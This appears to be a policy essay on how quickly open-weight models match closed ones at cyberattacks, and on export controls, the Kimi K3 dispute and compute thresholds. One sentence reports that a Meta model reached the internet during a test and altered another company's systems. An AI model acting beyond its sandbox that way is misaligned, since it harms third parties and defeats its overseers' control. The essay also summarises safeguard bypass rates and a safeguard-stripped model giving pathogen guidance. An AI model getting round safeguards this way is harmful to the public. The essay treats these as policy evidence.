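The best-documented case involves The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small company with weak defences. A model starts with access to the network of about 20 machines and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. If the lag is 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model should have done the same between August and November.

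*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the attack in July, in one of ten attempts. Moonshot had not yet published the model's weights, but TechInformed reports that it later did.

Counting from the first success, the open-weight model Kimi K3 was only about three months behind the closed models, but it was not nearly as good at the attack. It finished in one of its ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of anything from under 1% to about 45%, while the best closed models finished in six or seven of ten. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. On ExploitBench, the most serious outcome is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve this in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it in an average of 20.

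GLM-5.3 came closer to matching closed models. On 14 August, Z.ai warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

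Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, and a warning about a poorly protected Chinese rival serves the company's interests. Judging by Epoch's figures, the warning may also have been a little early. Lee and Barry place GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. The two findings can both be right, because Epoch's index combines several cyber tests, while Anthropic was describing the ability to build complete exploits.

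By then, the best closed models could do much harder tasks. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a better-protected simulated network, in every completed run. AISI had planted a way through The Last Ones but not through Zero Energy. The models worked out their own attack methods and built some of their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gave the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

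Zero Energy is still easier to attack than a well-run company. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI's safeguards were also disabled. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, so if the lag of 4 to 7 months held, an open-weight model would reach this level between January and April 2027. That is an extrapolation from two models. AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

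### What a few months are good for

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have something similar without safeguards. Anthropic used it this way when it gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A few months is enough to repair a lot of software if somebody maintains it and its users install updates.

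But finding a flaw protects nobody until the repair reaches users, and publishing the repair can reveal the flaw. Firefox is open-source, so its security fixes may become public before users receive the update. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and that the victim only had to click once. Against this kind of attack, a head start of several months matters less than the days or weeks between publishing a fix and shipping the update. A software maker can shorten that gap by keeping fixes private until the update ships, though open-source projects would have to change how they work.

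The interval is also too short to build the biological defences that Amodei expects to take years, or to fix machines that their owners can't easily update, such as some hospital equipment and factory controllers. While a capability stays closed, only the teams chosen to use it get a head start. The journalists Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools too. But getting GLM-5.3 doesn't give them a head start, because attackers get it on the same day.

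By the time an open-weight model matches a closed one, the capability may also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that, on tasks both models always completed, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. Someone attacking thousands of small companies would care more about that difference than about having the best model. Attackers who want to avoid rented computers, where a supplier might notice them, need models that run on their own computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

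### Whether the lag could widen

All these measurements come from a period when leading developers sold access to most of their best models and several Chinese companies gave their weights away. Leading developers may keep more of their best models private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Rivals would then have no outputs from those models to distil, and the lag might grow. The lag would also be harder to measure, since outsiders could start timing it only once they knew the capability existed.

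GLM-5.3 gives some idea of how much secrecy helps. Z.ai probably had little chance to copy Mythos Preview, because access to it was restricted. If Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3, Z.ai still reached a similar ability to build exploits within about five months, through its own research or by learning from weaker public models. If Epoch is right to place GLM-5.3 lower, withholding Mythos Preview may have worked better than Anthropic's account suggests.

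Open developers could also stop publishing. Z.ai's two-week delay was voluntary, but China's proposed export limits could keep some models from foreign users for longer. Few companies make the leading open-weight models, so a few decisions could have a large effect. Even if all of them stopped, the lag would grow by only one month each month and would take years to become long enough to refute the premise. The models they had already published would stay in circulation, and one strong release from any developer could close most of the gap at once.

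## National rules and models released abroad

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so other governments that want to restrict these models can't simply give the developers orders. The fifth premise, that a rule binds only those its maker can reach, therefore depends on how much a government can still do when a foreign company publishes weights.

### What a national rule can attach to

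A law needs somebody or something to act on. For AI models there are five main candidates.

| Target | What a government can do | Effect on weights published abroad |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's home country | Require tests or a licence from companies based there | None, unless the foreign government does the same |
| The domestic market | Refuse to buy a model, or stop companies selling services built on it | Limits business use, but a free download involves no sale |
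| The hosting site | Order sites and cloud companies to remove the model | Makes it harder to get and run, but foreign copies remain |
| The user | Forbid people to download or run it | Deters companies more than criminals, and nobody abroad |
| The hardware | Restrict chips and rented computing power | Can delay a model before release, but can't undo publication |

American law leaves wide gaps in the government's power to restrict open models released abroad. The Entity List, one of its main trade sanctions, restricts what American companies may supply to a listed firm. Stout (2026) points out in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that listing a Chinese developer would not stop an American from downloading its model. Export rules generally don't cover freely published software either. The president can restrict foreign transactions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but that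 law exempts informational materials, and courts relied on the exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout, who opposes banning open models, expects rules about services and transactions to hold up better in court. His examples include bans on government purchases and orders like those against Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. Congress could write a new law, but a president acting alone would face these obstacles.

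Hosting sites and cloud companies may be easier to control. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that users have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which must obey an American ban. The argument is stronger for large models than for small ones. Kimi K3 has at least two trillion parameters, which take up at least a terabyte even at half a byte each, so hardly anyone can run it on a personal computer. But a determined user can find a copy on a foreign site and rent foreign servers, and the models that fit on a personal computer keep improving.

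A government has the best chance of affecting a foreign model before its release by controlling access to hardware. In November 2026, the United States extended its chip controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* said that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, could need a year or more between major releases instead of six months if it lost all its overseas computing. That could delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027.

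Z.ai has missed its November target for GLM-5.5. The new rule is unlikely to be the main reason, since it took effect only on 19 November and one source partly blamed American companies' better defences against distillation. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says he expects the defences to slow updates to existing models soon, and the computing limits to affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagships.

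If the longer delays happen, an American rule will have slowed Chinese developers who never agreed to it. That would count against the broad claim that national rules cannot affect developers abroad. But the companies are looking for ways around the rule. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later, according to Stout, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had built the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. He also said Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". Moonshot denied that its gains came from distillation and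 told Chinese media that they came from changes to the model's architecture.

Outsiders can't check either account. Fable 5 had come out only in June, so if Moonshot copied it, it probably did so late in K3's training. As Stout notes, the alleged offences were fraudulent access and chip smuggling. They would be just as serious if Moonshot had kept K3's weights private, and a ban on downloading the model would not address them.

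The safety case for banning Chinese models was weak in July. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them, and gave national security as the reason. The Decoder noted that even Kimi K3 was far behind leading Western models on cybersecurity tests, but thought the security concern could prove valid later. The release of GLM-5.3 a month later made that concern more plausible.

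A ban on particular models would affect fewer harmless users than a blanket ban, but officials would have to decide what counts as the same model. If an American company fine-tunes Kimi K3 for legal work and gives it a new name, the ban either covers the result or leaves an easy way around it. Officials would also need to test each new release quickly, because people can download it during testing.

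Part of the American argument was economic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models. Stout replies that Ball can't claim both that frontier models remain valuable and that open ones will destroy the incentive to build them. But both claims can be true, because a new model could be very valuable to its users and still earn its developer too little if a free substitute arrives within months. Stout is more convincing when he says that a complaint about unfair pricing belongs in trade law. A complainant there would need evidence of underpricing and injury, and usually a plausible account of how a company that gives its product away could raise prices later to recover its losses.

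On 24 July, more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restrictions. Its main arguments are that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training one, keep customers from depending on a single supplier, and give defenders models comparable to those attackers use. The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. It asks the government to fund shared data and testing tools, expand access to computing, and avoid premature restrictions. It distinguishes distillation as a common training technique from unlawful copying, and recommends targeted laws and contracts to deal with the copying.

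The letter never mentions China, although the dispute was over Chinese models. Its argument that broad access helps defenders applies to Kimi K3 as much as to an American model, but its argument about American leadership doesn't. A reader could fully accept the leadership argument and still support banning Kimi K3 while subsidizing American open models.

The signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Hugging Face and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Many of them profit from open models. According to The Decoder, Microsoft and Google sell access to such models, and many supporters want to limit the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's signature is harder to interpret, because the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. The Times report relies on private conversations, but if it is accurate, the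 industry was less united than the list of signatories suggests.

The threatened sanctions had not been imposed by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. It describes other measures instead, including bans on government purchases, technical defences by American companies and support for American open models. Companies and government agencies can take these measures without having to stop anyone from downloading a model.

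### Leaving open weights out of American testing

The US government also runs a voluntary programme that reviews advanced models before release. It has published little about the programme, but MacCarthy reports that it "apparently" excludes open-weight models, whether Chinese or American. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association in defence of open models.

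One argument for the exclusion is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit organisation, asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This doesn't fully answer the argument, since the developer of a closed model can still intervene.

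Reviewers can remove a model's safeguards and test what it can do without them, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't withdraw the weights if testers find a problem later.

Another argument is that nobody could enforce a ban on a model that failed a test. The reporter Tony Peng says that an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers from using the model, while bad actors abroad would download it anyway. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun bans disarm only the law-abiding, and notes that governments ban guns and child pornography even though some people still obtain them. The comparison works for harms that grow with the number of offenders, such as fraud, because a ban that deters most offenders prevents most of the harm. It works less well for an engineered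 pandemic, which one person with one copy of the model might be able to start.

A review could also put American developers at a disadvantage. If only US companies had to submit open models, Meta and the start-up Reflection AI would face a requirement that Moonshot avoided. MacCarthy would therefore require safety testing for every model, foreign or domestic, before it could enter the American market. That gives the government some leverage over Z.ai, which sells its models through Amazon's cloud service, but much less over a developer that gives its weights away and earns little in the United States.

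The main argument against the exclusion is that publishing a model's weights doesn't remove its risks. In August, Meta disclosed that an outside tester's setup error had let its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet during a security test, and that the model had altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. If the exclusion works as MacCarthy understands it, Meta would need no review for the newer model, even though it could never recall the weights once they were published. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would also have a reason to publish.

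The government can still learn what open models can do despite the exclusion. CAISI has already tested several Chinese ones, including Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. A formal review before release would mainly add time and a chance to ask for changes. Chinese developers could refuse to take part, but American developers would find it harder to refuse, and the case for including them doesn't depend on what Moonshot does.

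### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government, unlike the American one, can give Moonshot and Z.ai direct orders. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met leading developers to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, including open ones. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* observed that China could already legally limit open releases but had not done so, which suggested that officials did not yet think the security risks required it.

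On 16 October, that ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) counts 23 AI technologies among them. A company would need a licence to export a large model's core technology, such as its weights, source code and architecture, if the model met any of three tests. ChinaTalk (2026) worked out which models would meet at least one.

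| Test | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | None; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ | Misses large models that are cheap to train |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Developers can choose a smaller design |
| World top 10 in certain capabilities at the time of export | Depends on the ranking | The draft names no ranking body |

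The first two tests give different results because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network processes each token. The name of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates that it has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active at a time. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × active parameters × training tokens. By that rule, the model would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would reach that level after about 7 trillion tokens.

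Developers may be able to stay well below a parameter limit without giving up much capability. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. The ranking test could still apply to such a model. It is also very broad, since ChinaTalk reports that the rankings could cover safety, training efficiency and the number of requests a model receives, as well as performance.

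Some other entries come closer to listing dangerous capabilities. The draft would ban exports of certain AI technology for writing malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, and require a licence for advanced technology that finds software flaws. Its biomedical part would ban exports of techniques for giving pathogens new or enhanced abilities, known as gain-of-function modification.

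The effect on open weights depends on two exceptions. AI technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source publication, would fall outside the controls. Restricted technology that a company wants to open-source might also qualify for "automatic authorization". A developer could therefore need a licence only when it publishes, and receive it automatically. Officials would then have a record of releases without preventing any, but they could make the rule much stricter later by no longer granting the licence automatically. ChinaTalk points out that developers also have a reason to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final.

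Closed services would face even lighter rules. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and online services without an export licence. Installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, though the licence might be automatic if the Chinese provider owned the servers. A company unsure of its legal position might therefore sell access instead of publishing weights, even if nobody ordered it to.

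One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register before exporting them, and the requirement also applies to exports that were already under way. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that companies can't yet rely on the proposed easier treatment, because it is only part of the draft. The duty to register covers sales of technology, licences for its use abroad, and transfers of ownership or control to foreigners. It is less clear whether it covers a developer that only uploads weights. The registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

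The Ministry of Commerce says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk sees the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. Chinese analysts told the state-run Global Times, in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), that updating the catalogue was necessary for national security and to stop core technologies from leaving the country. The draft's design fits the commercial explanation better. A government worried mainly about dangerous capabilities would have little reason to measure a model's popularity, or to exempt a model because anyone can already download it.

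The consultation closed on 15 November, but the draft had not become law by early December. On 1 December, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) said that the final scope was still to be determined. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described the measures as a proposal.

### Whether restraint at home sends users abroad

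Opponents of restrictions argue that restricting a model in one country only moves users to another country's models. When a government's restrictions make a model less available or less dependable, its users switch to a foreign model that is almost as good and often cheaper. The dangerous capability remains available, while the restricting country loses sales and whatever influence it had over how people use AI.

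In early June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of an AI music company, told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that the episode was "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. Dawn also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June, and that DeepSeek took a clear lead.

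Most of that period came before the June order, so the order can't explain most of the fall unless nearly all of it happened in the last few weeks. Price is an obvious alternative explanation, because closed models were getting more expensive and companies could download GLM-5.2 for free. OpenRouter's customers are also among the easiest to win over, because the service makes it easy to change models. A hospital or bank that has built its systems around one supplier would switch more slowly.

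The share could also have fallen without anyone giving up American models. If total use of OpenRouter doubled over those months, use of the three companies' models would have grown by 20% even as their share fell from 55% to 33%. Monthly figures on total use, prices and the kinds of work people did would help separate the effect of the June restrictions from other causes. Without those figures, the OpenRouter data show that users had good alternatives and were willing to use them, but not that regulation made them switch.

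The effect of restraint also depends on who switches to an open model. Mengad's music company doesn't need a model that can attack a network, so an open model may replace Fable well enough for him. An attacker who wanted a full exploit in July would have gained much less from Kimi K3, which was far worse at building exploits than the leading American models. Restraint can therefore keep a dangerous capability from some people for months, until an open model catches up. The claim that restraint "only" moves users is too strong at first but becomes more accurate over time.

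Others reply that the countries exporting these models may come to want limits themselves. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if Mythos-level models are risky, "China will also not want them to be open". There is good reason to expect this, since criminals can use published weights against Chinese hospitals and power stations as easily as against American ones. Z.ai's decision to hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks and the entries on malicious code in Announcement 48 suggest some concern about misuse.

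But ChinaTalk credits openness with winning Chinese companies trust, worldwide adoption and brand recognition, despite the lost revenue. The proposed automatic licences would preserve most of those benefits. A shared interest in limits will probably appear first where the danger to China itself is obvious and the commercial loss is small. It may not extend to a general-purpose model whose programming ability attracts customers around the world.

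Chinese restraint alone wouldn't be enough either, because Meta, Reflection AI and France's Mistral could keep releasing open-weight models. If Washington excludes its own open-weight developers from review, it is in a weak position to ask Beijing to restrict Chinese ones. MacCarthy similarly argues that the exclusion gives away an incentive for China to cooperate.

### How far the US–China talks have gone

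Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, and said the next exchange would be by November, while China called them an "AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be in November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

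The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared methods could eventually support a common standard for deciding which models are too dangerous to publish. The alert channel was less developed than its announcement suggested. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left it unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

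Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), while Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

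These commitments would not stop either country's companies from publishing a model. The dispute over chips makes a stricter agreement harder to reach. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

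If they did decide to limit open releases, the agreement would be easier to monitor than one on training, because a company can train a model in secret but can't publish its weights openly without the other government noticing. The harder part would be agreeing in advance on which capabilities make a model too dangerous to publish and who tests for them, because a release that violated the agreement couldn't be undone.

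## Compute thresholds as the trigger for regulation

Governments that regulate AI developers must decide which models their rules cover. Ideally, the rules would cover models with dangerous capabilities, but developers may not discover those capabilities until training is over. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States therefore chose to use training compute, the amount of arithmetic needed to train a model, which developers can calculate in advance. A compute threshold is the amount above which legal duties begin.

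### Why lawmakers count training compute

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before starting it. The usual rule of thumb is

C = 6ND

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the network does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many, which brings the total to 6.

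Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the 10²⁶ that American lawmakers have used.

An outsider can estimate training compute from how long the chips ran and how fast they worked. Meta's chips ran for about 31 million hours in total. If each chip did 350 trillion useful operations a second, roughly a third of its theoretical maximum, the total comes to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator with access to a data centre's records could use this method to roughly check a developer's figure.

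The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires officials to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute meets these criteria fairly well as a trigger, while a capability test can't settle whether the law applies until there is a model to test.

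Compute also correlates roughly with capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that regulators could expect larger training runs to produce more capable models, and could find the companies responsible because such runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy. The burden then falls on a few rich companies and not on their users. A university group that fine-tunes a small model will never come near 10²⁵ FLOP.

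No research shows that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that most supporters of SB 1047, a Californian bill, defended the number as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. ChinaTalk traces the number to a US executive order of October 2023, though Anderljung and colleagues had already suggested it that summer.

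### What the laws require

| Law | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None, but the developer can contest the classification | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | A separate threshold for large data centres | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
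| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report critical incidents within 15 days | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | The same revenue test | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents and a duty to file details of ownership | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

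The EU also has a lower threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission describes this amount of compute as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the rule of thumb, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B used. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document them, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

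The additional duties in the table apply to models with systemic risk. The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the additional duties end. Otherwise, they apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

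The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-source models from the documentation duties if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model, and if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so Meta couldn't rely on it for Llama 3.1 405B unless it persuaded the Commission to reclassify the model. Meta has until August 2027 to comply because it released that model before the rules began to apply.

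Some of the additional duties make little sense for open weights. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless when anyone can download them, and the developer will struggle to track serious incidents because it can't see how people use their copies. The duty to test the model and reduce its risks matters more, but the developer has to do most of that work before publishing the weights.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), share most of their definitions. Anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above the threshold is a frontier developer and must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that took in more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates' revenue, is a large frontier developer. It must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses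 and limits catastrophic risks, publish summaries of those assessments, and report regularly on the risks of using its models internally.

Only large developers face the main fines, which are up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York, they are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A start-up with billions from investors but few customers could therefore train a frontier model and owe some duties under both laws without risking those fines.

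Neither American law exempts open weights. Making a model available for people to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so publishing weights triggers the same report as launching a closed service. Both laws also limit the marginal-risk defence, under which a developer can disregard information that people could already find elsewhere. The defence doesn't apply if the only other source is another foundation model, so a developer can't excuse dangerous outputs by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers. Allowing that excuse would let small increases in risk accumulate.

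New York originally planned a stricter law. The version passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The governor signed the amended version as the final law (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

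### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years it takes to fall from C₁ to C₂ is

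t = log(C₁ / C₂) / log r.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The compute needed for a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2026 would thus drop below even the European threshold by about August 2028 at the threefold rate, or October 2027 at the sixfold rate. The American thresholds would stop covering the capability almost immediately, since any gain in efficiency would bring the compute required below 10²⁶.

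Supporters of thresholds can reply that the leading developers also use the better methods, and combine them with more compute. A new dangerous capability should therefore still appear first in a model above the threshold, which gives officials and defenders some warning. This is a good argument for using thresholds as an early warning, but they don't help with later models that reach the same capability with less compute, and recently these have come within months.

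ChinaTalk reports that the largest Chinese model released by October 2026 used only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is right, GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compare with Mythos Preview, used at most a fifth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that would make it a frontier model under California or New York law. It might still exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Part of the explanation is that many Chinese models use the sparse mixture-of-experts design, so only their active parameters count towards N. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. If every parameter had been active throughout, the total would have been about 6 × 10²⁵. Even with the smaller total, DeepSeek-V3 came close to GPT-4's level on several tests.

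The low compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 is accurate, but the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model. Counting all of a model's parameters, as China's draft export rules do, would bring more of the sparse models under the law, though developers can respond by designing smaller models.

Distillation lets a follower save even more. To address this, New York's original bill would have treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. That was a fairly low bar, since DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of V3. The amended law has no such clause.

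The clause would have been hard to enforce anyway, as the unresolved dispute over Kimi K3 suggests. The bill also defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one, so a developer could have argued that its model was as big as the original. To check this when the original model was closed, officials would have needed that model's developer to reveal its size.

### Computation that the count leaves out

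A model can perform better without further training if its user lets it work for longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, as the turning point. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and its answers improved with more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, though its training almost certainly used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A few months later, o1-mini's successor, o3-mini, matched the full o1 in those fields.

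Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, since the weights don't change. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Reasoning a hundred times longer takes about 8 × 10¹⁷, still a tiny fraction of the training compute. That extra compute might be enough to solve a much harder problem, but it doesn't count toward the total that determines which duties apply.

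Caputo warns that covering the computation a model uses to reason under the AI Act would mean stretching the phrase about cumulative computation used for training a long way. When he wrote, larger pre-training runs had reportedly begun to disappoint, though he acknowledged disagreement about that. The legal difficulty remains even if larger runs keep improving models, because two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do when they have time to reason.

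A fixed training-compute threshold will still cover many of the best models, because their developers usually combine large training runs with long reasoning. It is most likely to miss small models that reason for a long time, which also tend to be the easiest to download and run privately.

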